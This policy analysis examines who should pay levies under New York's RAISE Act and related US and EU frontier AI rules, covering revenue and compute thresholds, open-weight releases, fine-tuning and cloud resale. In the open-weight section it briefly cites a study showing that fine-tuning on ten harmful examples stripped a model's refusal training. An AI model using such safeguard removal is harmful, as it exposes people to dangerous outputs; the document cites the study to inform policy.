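New York and California call a frontier developer "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York text doesn't limit this to revenue from AI or from New York customers. A bank with $20 billion in revenue that trained one frontier model would qualify, even if the model earned nothing.

The office could easily check a listed company's revenue in its published audited accounts, but it would have to ask a private developer for its accounts. National Law Review's compliance guide advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, affiliate revenue, New York connections and any exceptions. The office could require firms to file that memorandum when they register. A firm near the threshold could still try to stay under it by delaying a contract from December to January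 or accepting shares instead of cash.

The biggest weakness of a revenue test is that it can miss a laboratory that spends billions before it sells anything. Spending on AI is a better measure of such a firm's activity. New York's earlier text used a spending test, which covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The March 2026 amendment replaced it with California's revenue test.

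The federal bills moved in the opposite direction. The June discussion draft would have applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI, including training, security and evaluation, over the preceding 36 months. The bill counts this spending whether the firm records it as an expense or as an investment, so firms can't hide it by choosing one over the other.

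Attributing spending to model development is more difficult. If an engineer spends half the week improving a model and half building an app around it, someone has to decide how much of the salary counts. A diversified company could describe much of its AI work as ordinary product development. A regulator would need accounting rules and occasional audits to make a spending test reliable.

### What a model can do

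A law could instead cover developers whose models show a dangerous capability in testing, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. This approach is closest to the reason for regulating, and it would cover the developer of a dangerous model however little it spent on training. The EU's AI Act partly takes this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users.

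Capability is a poor basis for a charge. Experts disagree about which tests matter, and results vary with the tools and time testers give a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a trigger based on dangerous properties would discourage developers from investigating or disclosing those properties. That incentive would be stronger if developers also had to pay a fee after a bad result. Having officials designate who pays avoids some of these problems, but a firm could not predict whether it would be charged.

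### A connection with the territory

The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. A San Francisco company that sells a chatbot to people in Buffalo is therefore covered, even without a New York office. Sending a model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment.

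The office can check this connection from billing addresses, app-store listings and job advertisements. A developer could avoid the charge by refusing New York customers and keeping its staff and servers elsewhere, but it would lose a market of about 20 million people to save a modest sum. Having no office in the state is unlikely to be a strong legal defence, because the US Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018) that a state can make sellers collect its sales tax even if they have no physical presence there. The test is harder to apply to open-weight releases and cloud sales, because someone other than the developer may bring the model into the state.

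The FRONTIER Act uses a wider test, covering models that firms make available or use "in interstate or foreign commerce". Almost any commercial developer in the United States would meet it.

### How the laws and bills compare

California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws by October 2026 (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). The table compares them with the federal bill as introduced and the EU's law.

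| Law or bill | Training computation | Size of firm, with affiliates | Main duties at this level | Who pays a levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500m in the previous calendar year | Safety framework, registration, risk summaries | Large developers |
| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500m in the previous calendar year | Safety framework, risk summaries | Nobody |
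| Illinois, SB 315 | No figure in press accounts | No figure in press accounts | Safety framework; annual independent audit from 2028 | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months: revenue over $50m and AI spending of at least $1bn | Safety framework, registration, annual audit | Large developers, for registration costs only |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 36 months: revenue over $5bn and AI spending of at least $10bn | The above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed organisation | As for the large tier |
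| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Over 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting, security | Nobody |

The Illinois row has little detail because The Paypers describes the state's requirements only as similar to California's, with audits added. The audit date comes from Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The federal rows may change because the revisions Trahan outlined in November would expand independent verification.

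Every American text whose thresholds appear in the table places duties on some firms too small to meet its size test. A New York frontier developer with $50 million in revenue must report incidents, publish a transparency report when it deploys a model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it owes no levy. The Attorney General's penalties in the Act also apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that failed to report an incident would break the law but face no fine under that section. California divides duties similarly. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that all frontier developers there must report incidents and give whistleblowers a way to raise concerns, while only large ones must publish safety frameworks.

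There are good reasons to ask for reports from firms that pay nothing. A small laboratory's incident report may be valuable to the public and take little work to write, and charging the firm might discourage it from making itself known. But the large developers would have a stronger complaint about covering the cost if the office spent most of its time on firms outside their group.

### Rules for models and rules for companies

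Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argue that regulation should begin with the company and its activities. They suggest covering any firm that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This threshold is much higher than the FRONTIER Act's, which is $1 billion over three years.

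Part of their case is that the technology changes faster than companies and their budgets do. A computation threshold can miss small models with strong capabilities, and as chips become cheaper it can also cover ordinary firms far behind the frontier. Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to vet its staff or let someone steal a secret training method, or two of its models might be harmless separately but dangerous in combination. Rules about the company can cover these risks, and they avoid arguments over when an updated model becomes a new one.

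The usual objection is that a company can restructure more easily than it can retrain a model, so a developer might spread its research over several subsidiaries so that none spends enough to qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that an attempt would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. Their approach would miss firms well behind the frontier, and they admit to having no very good answer to the objection that dangerous capabilities might spread to those firms.

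Their case for simplicity is less convincing. Their sample definition covers research aimed at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A regulator would have to decide which projects have that aim before it could add up their costs. Disputes over how to classify expenses would replace disputes over how to count operations, although accountants have more experience with classifying expenses.

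It is better to charge a levy per company than per model. A company has accounts and a legal address, and it continues to exist after it withdraws a model. Under a per-model levy, a developer would pay less if it grouped five models under one name, and more if it released a small improvement under a new name. The exception is a service fee for testing a particular model, which is better charged per model.

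New York combines the two approaches. A company comes under the law by training one model above 10^26 FLOP, and whether it pays depends on its revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a sensible intermediate step. The mixture suits a levy well, because the office has to establish only that a developer has one model over the threshold. Most disputes about counting operations disappear for a firm whose largest model is far above it.

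### How many firms would pay

New York will probably charge only a few developers at first. Tech Times named four companies that the June federal draft would cover: Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier firms at five to ten in 2025. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, spoke of a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

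Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also develop general-purpose models and easily pass the revenue test, so whether they must pay depends on how much computation their models used. The same goes for Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance if their models are available in New York. A reasonable estimate is that five to twelve firms will receive the first bills. If they split the $10.4 million reported for New York's office equally, each would pay about $2.1 million with five payers or $870,000 with twelve.

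The number of developers covered could grow quickly. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25. One company may own many of these models. If each developer had six on average, which is a guess, the 45 to 148 models would belong to roughly eight to 25 developers. The revenue and territorial tests would then exclude some of them.

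Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that covers models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year. This threshold would keep the group that must pay near the frontier, but a firm could drop out of the group because a competitor had trained a larger model.

New York's thresholds are in the statute, so the office can recommend changes in its annual reports but the legislature has to make them. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise its thresholds by regulation, and would require a review at least every two years. The official could not lower them, so if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover those models.

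### The step at $500 million

A fixed threshold creates a sudden jump in what a firm owes. Suppose eight developers share $10.4 million equally, so each pays $1.3 million. One of them has revenue of $501 million and would have paid nothing with revenue of $499 million. If it keeps 30 cents of profit from each dollar of sales, the extra $2 million in sales earns it $600,000, and the fee leaves it $700,000 worse off.

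The effect covers only a narrow range of revenue. At the same profit margin, the developer needs about $503.3 million in revenue to be as well off as it was at $499 million, and a fast-growing firm passes through that range in days. Crossing the threshold also means paying staff to write a safety framework and prepare risk summaries, which makes the jump in costs larger. Still, few firms that can afford a $140 million training run would hold back their growth to avoid these costs.

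Graduated rates reduce the jump at the threshold. The department could charge only for revenue above $500 million. If the payers had $100 billion of such revenue between them, a rate of 0.0104 per cent would raise $10.4 million. A developer with revenue of $501 million would pay $104, and one with $10.5 billion would pay $1.04 million. Size classes, which the department already uses for virtual-currency firms, are a cruder method. If the smallest of the eight developers counted as a quarter of a payer, it would owe about $359,000 and the others about $1.43 million each. This would make the jump at the threshold smaller but add another between classes.

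Averaging revenue over several years makes a firm's status harder to manipulate. Delaying a $50 million contract by a month can take a developer below the threshold under a one-year test, but it moves a three-year average by less than $17 million. The department's virtual-currency levy does this in a mild form, averaging customers' holdings over several quarter-ends, as CryptoSlate describes. But AI developers grow so fast that an average can lag far behind their current revenue. A firm with revenues of $50 million, $300 million and $1 billion in successive years averages $450 million and would still pay nothing. New York would also need to amend the Act to use an average when deciding who pays, because the Act specifies the preceding calendar year. The office has more freedom to use an average when dividing the bill.

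Counting affiliates' revenue stops a developer from avoiding the fee by splitting itself up. If a firm with $900 million in revenue divides into two companies with $450 million each, both still belong to a group above the threshold. Under the same rule, Alphabet's revenue counts toward Google DeepMind's. New York's definition covers anyone who "directly or indirectly" controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares a controller with it.

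The RAISE Act does not say how much ownership amounts to control. That could matter for a young laboratory in which a large technology company holds 30 per cent of the shares. Federal banking law treats 25 per cent of a class of voting shares as control, and New York's insurance law presumes control at 10 per cent. The office could set a percentage by rule. The FRONTIER Act defines an affiliate as an entity that controls another "through an intermediary", or is controlled in that way. Read literally, this excludes a parent that owns a developer directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, but a developer near a threshold would have an incentive to rely on it.

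### Universities, young firms and models kept in-house

The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. A large private university can have revenue well over $500 million, so without the exemption it would pay like a company if it trained a frontier model. The exemption doesn't cover universities in other states. Empire AI, the state's computing partnership, has a separate exemption that is not limited to research.

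The earlier text exempted academic research only if the university did not later assign the work to another party, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final text omits this condition. A university could therefore train a model as research and transfer it to a company, which could argue that it had never trained a frontier model itself. This is unlikely for now because frontier training runs are expensive, but the office could ask about such transfers when a company registers.

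Young firms with large budgets but no revenue are a more immediate gap. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without a product on sale. A firm in that position would owe New York nothing, however large a model it trained, unless an affiliate had enough revenue. The FRONTIER Act would not cover it either, because a developer must meet both of the bill's financial tests to count as large. A developer that had spent $2 billion and earned nothing would meet only one.

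Exempting a true start-up makes sense because it may have little money and may require little work from the office. That reasoning does not apply to a developer with billions to spend, for which a $1.3 million share would be a minor expense. A legislature could cover such developers by charging any firm that meets either test, for example revenue above $500 million or annual AI spending above $1 billion.

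A developer might also keep its most capable model for its own staff, perhaps to automate research. New York's levy doesn't depend on deployment, so using a model internally at a New York office should be enough to trigger it. A company that trained and used its only frontier model entirely in Texas would owe New York nothing. Similarly, the EU's law generally applies only once a provider puts a model on the European market. The FRONTIER Act would probably reach more of these developers, since a company that uses a model in a business operating across state lines is arguably using it in interstate commerce.

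## Who pays when a model's weights are released openly

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and change without the developer's help. A regulator that wants to charge for supervising such a model has to choose between the developer, which may earn little from it, and other firms that use it but did not train it.

### From training to use

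Suppose a laboratory outside the United States trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which costs about $280 million at $2 per chip-hour. It uploads the weights to Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models, under a licence that lets anyone use them for free. Hosting companies copy the weights to their own servers and sell access. A US software company fine-tunes its copy, training it further on a smaller set of data, and sells the new version to hospitals. A bank runs another copy on its own machines.

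| Step | Who earns money | Who can reduce the risk | Whom New York can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Suppliers of chips and computing | Developer | Developer, if it has staff or assets in the US |
| Release | Usually nobody | Developer | As above |
| Download | Repository, from paid services | Repository, until copies spread | Repository, if it is American |
| Hosting | Host | Host | Host, through its customers and bank accounts |
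| Fine-tuning | Seller of the new version | The firm that fine-tunes | That firm, if it sells under its own name |
| Private use | User, indirectly | User | A business, but rarely an individual |

The developer can do the most to reduce the risk before the release, when it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test the model and decide not to publish the weights. Afterwards it cannot watch how people use their copies or take those copies back. Others can also undo any training it gave the model to refuse harmful requests. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and it then followed nearly any harmful instruction. OpenAI can screen the data that customers send to its fine-tuning service, but nobody can do that for weights on a private computer.

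After an open release, most of the money goes to other firms. Suppose customers spend $1 billion a year on the model, with $100 million going to the developer's own paid service, $700 million to hosts and $200 million to sellers of fine-tuned versions. A charge on the developer's revenue from the model would miss 90% of that spending. Releasing the weights can also keep the developer below New York's $500 million revenue threshold. If it has $300 million in total revenue and could have earned another $250 million by keeping the model closed, doing so would have brought its revenue to $550 million and required it to pay.

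Developers sometimes share in the income of companies that host their models. A court filing made public in 2025 showed that Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with some hosts of its Llama models. But a developer that uses a fully open licence has no right to demand a share.

### The leading open models

Chinese firms make most of the leading open-weight models. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi all release weights, and so do some American companies, including Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

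Open models trail the best closed ones by months. In spring 2026 the federal testing centre CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated in October 2025 that open models trailed by about three months on average. CAISI judged a single model and Epoch averaged over several years of releases, so the two figures do not show that the gap widened. If a closed model acquires a dangerous capability, people will probably be able to download a model with a similar capability within a year or so.

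Few of these models are likely to trigger New York's levy yet, because their developers have used much less computation than American laboratories. Z.ai reports that GLM-5, which it released in February 2026, uses 40 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The main training run therefore took roughly 6.8 × 10^24 operations, or 7 per cent of the state's threshold of 10^26. If Z.ai's training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, as those at the frontier have, one would pass the threshold in late 2027 or early 2028.

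New York's $500 million revenue threshold is a separate obstacle. Z.ai reported revenue of 312 million yuan for 2024, or about $43 million, less than a tenth of that amount. Its revenue has grown quickly since, but a company can train a strong model long before its sales reach the threshold.

### A foreign laboratory with $300 million in revenue

The laboratory in the example has passed the computing threshold, so the next question is whether it has deployed its model in New York. An open release counts as deployment under the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act because it lets other people use, modify and copy the model. The definition does not mention payment, so a free release counts too. A developer could hardly rely on the exception for evaluation if its licence allowed commercial use.

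The connection to New York is a little less certain. The laboratory uploads its files once, to a server that may be anywhere, and people in every country can download them. If people in Buffalo can download them, the laboratory has probably made the model available in New York. The Act also covers models "operating" in the state, which would include the copy on a New York bank's machines.

The laboratory is therefore very likely a frontier developer under the Act. It has a smaller developer's reporting duties, but with $300 million in revenue it owes no levy. Its affiliates' revenue also counts, however, and could make it owe one. DeepSeek, for example, shares a controlling owner with High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, so the fund's fees would count toward DeepSeek's revenue. If the laboratory itself had $600 million in revenue in 2027, it would be a large frontier developer in 2028 and could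 owe the levy then.

The office could still spend time on this model. Members of the public may report incidents involving it, and the large developers would pay for any review. The laboratory might report very little, because its 72 hours to report start only when it learns of an incident, and it cannot see what happens on other people's machines. The Act's definition of an incident also fits open models badly. It includes a death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to model weights, but nobody needs authorisation to copy published weights.

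The Act also does not say when a firm that has left AI stops owing a share of the yearly levy. Suppose a firm that meets the revenue test releases one model in 2027 and then abandons AI. It will always be a firm that "has trained" a frontier model. As long as its files stay in the repository, the state can argue that it is still making the model available. If it deletes them, other people's copies will keep operating in New York, but the firm will no longer be deploying anything there.

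A New York bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would cover more low-revenue developers by adding those whose spending on their models passed $1 billion within three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The laboratory would need to spend another $720 million on staff, research and other training runs to meet that test. The test might cover the best-funded open developers but miss those that spend less. It would affect the levy only if the bill also made these developers register and pay.

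### A US firm that fine-tunes the model

The software company fine-tunes the laboratory's model with 10^24 operations. The Act's count includes fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the new version's total is 2.01 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model.

It is less clear whether the company is a frontier developer. The Act requires that a person has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" at least the threshold amount of computing power to train it. The company has used a hundredth of that amount, so on a plain reading it is not a frontier developer.

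The office could argue the opposite, because the definition of a developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and those specifications count the original training run without requiring the developer to have carried it out. If the laboratory's total counts toward the company's, the company was already over the threshold when it began work on the model.

Courts would probably prefer the plain reading, because otherwise the words about what the person has used would add nothing, and a firm that briefly adjusted a very large model would become a frontier developer. The law firm DWT advises clients to consider whether their own training exceeds 10^26 operations, which supports the same reading. But its list of businesses outside the Act does not include those that change the weights of other people's models.

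The answer affects the levy only if the company and its affiliates have revenue above $500 million. The levy would then be out of proportion to the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million in chip time. If the company became the ninth firm to share a $10.4 million bill equally, it would owe about $1.16 million a year.

The plain reading has a gap, however. Suppose one firm releases a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations and another firm trains it further with 2 × 10^24 more. The new model's total of 1.01 × 10^26 is over the 10^26 threshold, but neither firm has used that many operations itself. Under New York's law, it would be a frontier model without a frontier developer, so nobody would have to report incidents or pay. The office could confirm by rule that only a firm's own computation counts, but the legislature would probably have to close the gap.

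### A large group that earns its money elsewhere

New York's text is clearest when a group with, say, $150 billion in advertising revenue trains a frontier model and gives away the weights. The group must register and pay because the revenue test covers all its income. Giving the weights to a charity it controls would not change this, because the Act applies to nongovernmental organisations and counts the revenue of affiliates.

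The group knows it must pay but not how much. Suppose it shares the $10.4 million bill with seven closed developers whose combined revenue is $100 billion. The group would pay $6.24 million if the department divided the bill by total revenue, $1.3 million if it divided the bill equally among firms, and nothing if it used revenue from selling AI models. Charging by AI sales alone would thus exempt a very rich developer that the Act plainly requires to pay.

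Meta has been the best-known example of such a group. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024 that releasing Llama openly did not undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to models was not its business model. Such a group can also gain indirectly, because a free model puts pressure on its rivals' prices.

### How the EU treats open releases and modifiers

The EU does not charge developers a fee for its supervision of general-purpose models, so its exemption for open-source models covers paperwork rather than fees. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer that qualifies need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or write documentation for firms that build on its model. If it is based outside the EU, it also need not appoint a representative there. All qualifying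 developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

The AI Office has started to enforce the obligations that remain. On 29 August 2026 it sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 reported that Chinese firms were among those that received requests late that month.

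To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails if it limits use to research or requires large users to obtain a separate licence. Meta's Llama licences have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain one, so they would fail. The developer also cannot require payment for the model or offer it only on its own website with advertisements, but it can sell optional support or a premium version. These conditions would be useful to any legislature that wanted to exempt open releases from a levy, because without them a developer could claim the exemption for weights published under a restrictive licence.

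The EU's exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) confirms that this exclusion was still in place in July 2026, when the Omnibus took effect. The laboratory's model used twenty times the computation at which the EU presumes such a risk, so the laboratory would normally have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative, test the model and report serious incidents. Every model large enough for New York's levy is also above the EU's computation threshold, so a New York exemption that copied the EU's rule would exempt almost nobody.

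The Commission has a clearer rule than New York for firms that modify models. A modifier normally becomes the provider of the new model, with a provider's duties, if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For the laboratory's model, a third is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations. The software company used 10^24, or 0.5 per cent of the original, so it does not become a provider. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The company is below this limit too, but a firm that used 5 × 10^24 would be above it. A developer that publishes how much computation it used can therefore spare some firms that modify its model a provider's duties.

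The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and their one-third test is only an indication of whether a modification has changed the model significantly. The Commission chose a proportion because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more computation than training a small one on the same data.

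The amount of computation used to modify a model is a weak guide to how its risk changes. Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with a tiny amount of training, far below the one-third threshold. Several firms could also modify a model one after another, each using a fifth of the original computation, and none would become a provider even if together they doubled the total. The test is better suited to a levy, because the effort a firm puts into a model is a reasonable basis for deciding whether it should help pay for supervision.

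Under the EU rules, the Commission counts inherited computation when it measures a model's size, and a separate one-third test determines whether a modifier is responsible for the model. New York's text covers both matters in two overlapping definitions. The state could not adopt the one-third test by rule, because on the plain reading a modifier must use 10^26 operations of its own to be responsible. That threshold is higher than the EU's for original models below 3 × 10^26 operations and lower for larger ones.

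### Four ways to handle the charge

New York could charge the releaser according to its training computation. If the office recovered $10.4 million this way and all the payers together had used 5 × 10^27 operations, the foreign laboratory's share would be 4 per cent, or $416,000, despite its low revenue. Open weights make the calculation easier to check, since officials can count the parameters in the files and need to ask only about the training data. But the estimate would still be rough. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30 per cent, which would change this bill by about $125,000 either way. The legislature would also have to extend the fee to smaller developers and decide how many years they should pay for a single training run.

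A one-off release fee would be simpler. If officials spent 400 hours reviewing a new open model, and New York charged the $318 an hour that the US nuclear regulator used in 2025, the fee would be $127,200, less than 0.05 per cent of the cost of the laboratory's training run. The fee should apply only to the original model, because people publish many fine-tuned versions and most earn little or nothing. A one-off fee would not cover incidents that happen years later. The state would also have little leverage over a foreign developer that released the weights and ignored the bill, since it could not stop people using the copies.

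Commercial hosts have the money to pay. A charge of 0.06 per cent on the $700 million that hosts earn from the laboratory's model would raise $420,000, about the same as the charge on computation. Hosts can also filter requests and refuse dangerous customers, so they have some control over the risk. But they are not developers under the current Act, and anyone who ran the model privately would avoid the charge, which would give large customers a small reason to do that. Hosts that offer hundreds of models would also have to separate their income from each one, and this is a lot of accounting to raise a few hundred thousand dollars.

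The state could instead exempt open releases and use taxes to pay for supervising them. If eight companies each paid $1.3 million and the legislature exempted two that released only open models, the other six would each pay $1.73 million unless taxpayers covered the missing $2.6 million. A firm that also sold a closed frontier model would gain nothing from the exemption under a levy that charged every company equally, because it would still have to pay.

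The argument for exemption is that open models are a public good. Researchers can study them directly, hospitals can run them without sending records to another company, and small firms can adapt them without permission. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), estimated that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by switching from closed models to open ones that were cheaper and at least as good. The figure is rough because they extrapolated it from one online marketplace. The developers of those open models would have received little of the saving, and charging developers for a model that earns them nothing could lead them to stop publishing it.

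Closed developers can object that an exemption for open models makes them subsidise a competitor. They would pay for the office to review incidents involving open models, while hosts sold access to them at lower prices. Open models may also create more of this work as they become more capable, since nobody can withdraw one after an incident. The largest beneficiary might be a group with $150 billion in revenue that publishes its weights partly to weaken its rivals.

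Judging by the amounts, it makes more sense to charge the large group than the fine-tuner. A share of $1.3 million is less than half of one per cent of the cost of a $280 million training run, so it is unlikely to stop a rich group from publishing a model. For a company that spends $1.4 million on fine-tuning, a share of $1.16 million would nearly double the cost of the project in its first year. The office could protect that company now with a rule on whose computation counts. The case for charging the foreign laboratory is less clear. It could afford its $416,000 share, but New York would have to amend the Act to claim the money and might then struggle to collect it. Until open models above the threshold are common, it could be cheaper for taxpayers to cover that share than for the state to pursue it.

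## Who pays when a model is trained on or sold through a cloud provider

Frontier developers often train their models on computers rented from cloud providers, and may sell access to the finished models through the same companies. A provider that sells a closed model has a contract with the developer and normally pays it, unlike most hosts of open-weight models. A regulator could therefore ask the provider for information about the developer, or for some of the developer's money. New York does neither, and its RAISE Act leaves some doubt about how to count sales made through providers.

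### Renting, reselling and developing

Google rents its AI chips to Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through its cloud platform and develops its own Gemini models. Under the RAISE Act, only its work on Gemini should make Google a frontier developer.

When a cloud provider rents out computers, its chips run the computation, but the customer writes the code, chooses the data and starts the training run. The Act covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, which in ordinary language means the customer. The developer is harder to identify if the provider's engineers help design the model and the two companies share the result. Under the New York State Senate's text, a "person" can be a joint venture or a "group of persons acting in concert", so the state could treat the partners as one developer and add up their computation.

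DWT tells its clients that the definition excludes platforms that only resell access. National Law Review adds that fine-tuning and material changes to a model "require closer assessment", so a platform that alters a model before selling it has more to check. The Act's disclosure section requires a statement only from large frontier developers, and the penalty is for lacking a required statement. The penalty clause could still worry a reseller because it applies to "any person" who deploys a "large frontier model" in New York without a statement, and a platform deploys a model when it makes it available to customers.

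A cloud provider that trains its own frontier model will almost certainly have to pay, like any other large developer. The office then has to decide whether the provider's income from reselling other firms' models counts towards its share.

New York could have spread the duties more widely. The AI Now Institute, a research group, describes a supply-chain approach that identifies the firms involved in each phase of AI development and gives each its own rules. The federal FRONTIER Act is closer to New York's approach. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the act would place the lightest requirements on companies that only use other firms' tools.

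### A $100 sale through a platform

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a developer's model through Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure, and the platform keeps $20 and passes $80 to the developer. Under the usual accounting rules, a company that controls a service before the customer receives it records the full price as revenue, while one that only arranges the sale records just its commission. If the platform controls the service, it records $100 and the developer records $80, so together they report $180 of revenue from $100 of spending.

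Whether a levy counts all of this depends on which of the two firms has to pay.

| Situation | Developer counts | Platform counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay the levy and use recorded revenue | $80 | $100 | $180 |
| Both pay and count only what they keep | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| Developer counts the customer's price; platform leaves out resales | $100 | – | $100 |
| Only the developer pays, and counts what it receives | $80 | – | $80 |
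| Developer is below the threshold; platform only resells | – | – | $0 |

Under cost recovery the total bill is fixed, so double counting changes each firm's share without raising more money. Suppose three firms divide a $9 million bill in proportion to revenue. Developer A sells $10 billion of access directly. Developer B's customers spend $10 billion through a platform, which keeps a fifth. The platform's owner also sells $10 billion of access to its own frontier model. The platform's owner records all $10 billion spent on B's models as revenue, and B records the $8 billion it receives. If the office used recorded revenue, A would pay $2.37 million, B $1.89 million and the platform's owner $4.74 million, although customers spent the same amount on each firm's models.

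A net rule, under which each firm counts only what it keeps, would change the bills to $3 million for A, $2.4 million for B and $3.6 million for the platform's owner. A gross rule, under which each developer counts everything customers paid for its models, would charge all three $3 million. The gross rule is fairer because a developer can't reduce its share by moving sales to a platform. It also works whether or not the platform pays the levy. The net rule needs only each firm's own accounts, while the gross rule requires the developer to know what customers paid, which may be unclear if the platform sells the model in a package with storage and other services.

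How a developer records sales through cloud platforms can decide whether it pays at all. If customers spend $600 million on its models through platforms that keep a fifth, the developer receives $480 million. It exceeds New York's $500 million threshold only if it records the customers' full spending as revenue. The Act doesn't define "annual gross revenues", so the office should specify which figure counts.

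Actual contracts can give the developer much less than an 80–20 split would. TechCrunch reported in November 2025 that Microsoft was passing OpenAI about 20 per cent of its revenue from Bing and from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, while OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its own revenue. On those terms, OpenAI would have received about $20 from a $100 sale on Azure, and a levy on the developer's receipts would have missed the remaining $80 or so unless Microsoft also had to pay.

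### Where a remotely used model operates

A hospital in Buffalo can use a model that runs on servers in Virginia, under a contract with Amazon in Seattle, without dealing with the developer. The RAISE Act's phrase "deployed, or operating in whole or in part" doesn't require the developer itself to deploy the model in New York, so Amazon's sale to the hospital is probably enough for the Act to apply.

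The registration clause is narrower, because it applies only when a large developer itself develops, deploys or operates a model in the state. A developer could argue that Amazon deployed the model. That argument would be weak if the developer's contract allowed Amazon to sell the model throughout the United States. The clause that imposes the levy also doesn't repeat the registration clause's condition.

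The word "operating" matters most when nobody in New York buys access. If a data centre near Albany runs a model for customers in Japan, the model is physically operating in the state. Platforms also move requests between data centres to balance the load, so a developer may not know that its model ran in New York for an hour. A model on servers in Oregon could also control a web browser on a computer in Manhattan for a customer in Texas. A literal reading of the Act might cover all three cases. The office could make coverage more predictable with a rule that a model counts as operating in New York if customers with billing addresses there can use it, or if servers there run it regularly.

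Location would matter again if the office divided the bill among developers according to their sales in New York. When a customer in Buffalo buys through Amazon, the developer's books might show only a payment from Amazon in Seattle, and the office would not count the sale. To count it, the office would need the platform's sales figures, broken down by customer address.

### What a provider knows about a training run

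A cloud provider knows who pays the bill, which chips the customer rents and for how long. It can usually also measure electricity use and the traffic between machines. It normally cannot see the customer's code, training data or model, because contracts and encryption protect them.

The provider can use its records to work out the most computation a customer could have done. If a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each can do at most 10^15 operations a second, the maximum is about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, just above New York's threshold. But chips in a large training run often work at around 40 per cent of their peak speed, which would put the real figure near 4 × 10^25. The provider also may not know whether the customer trained one large model or ten small ones.

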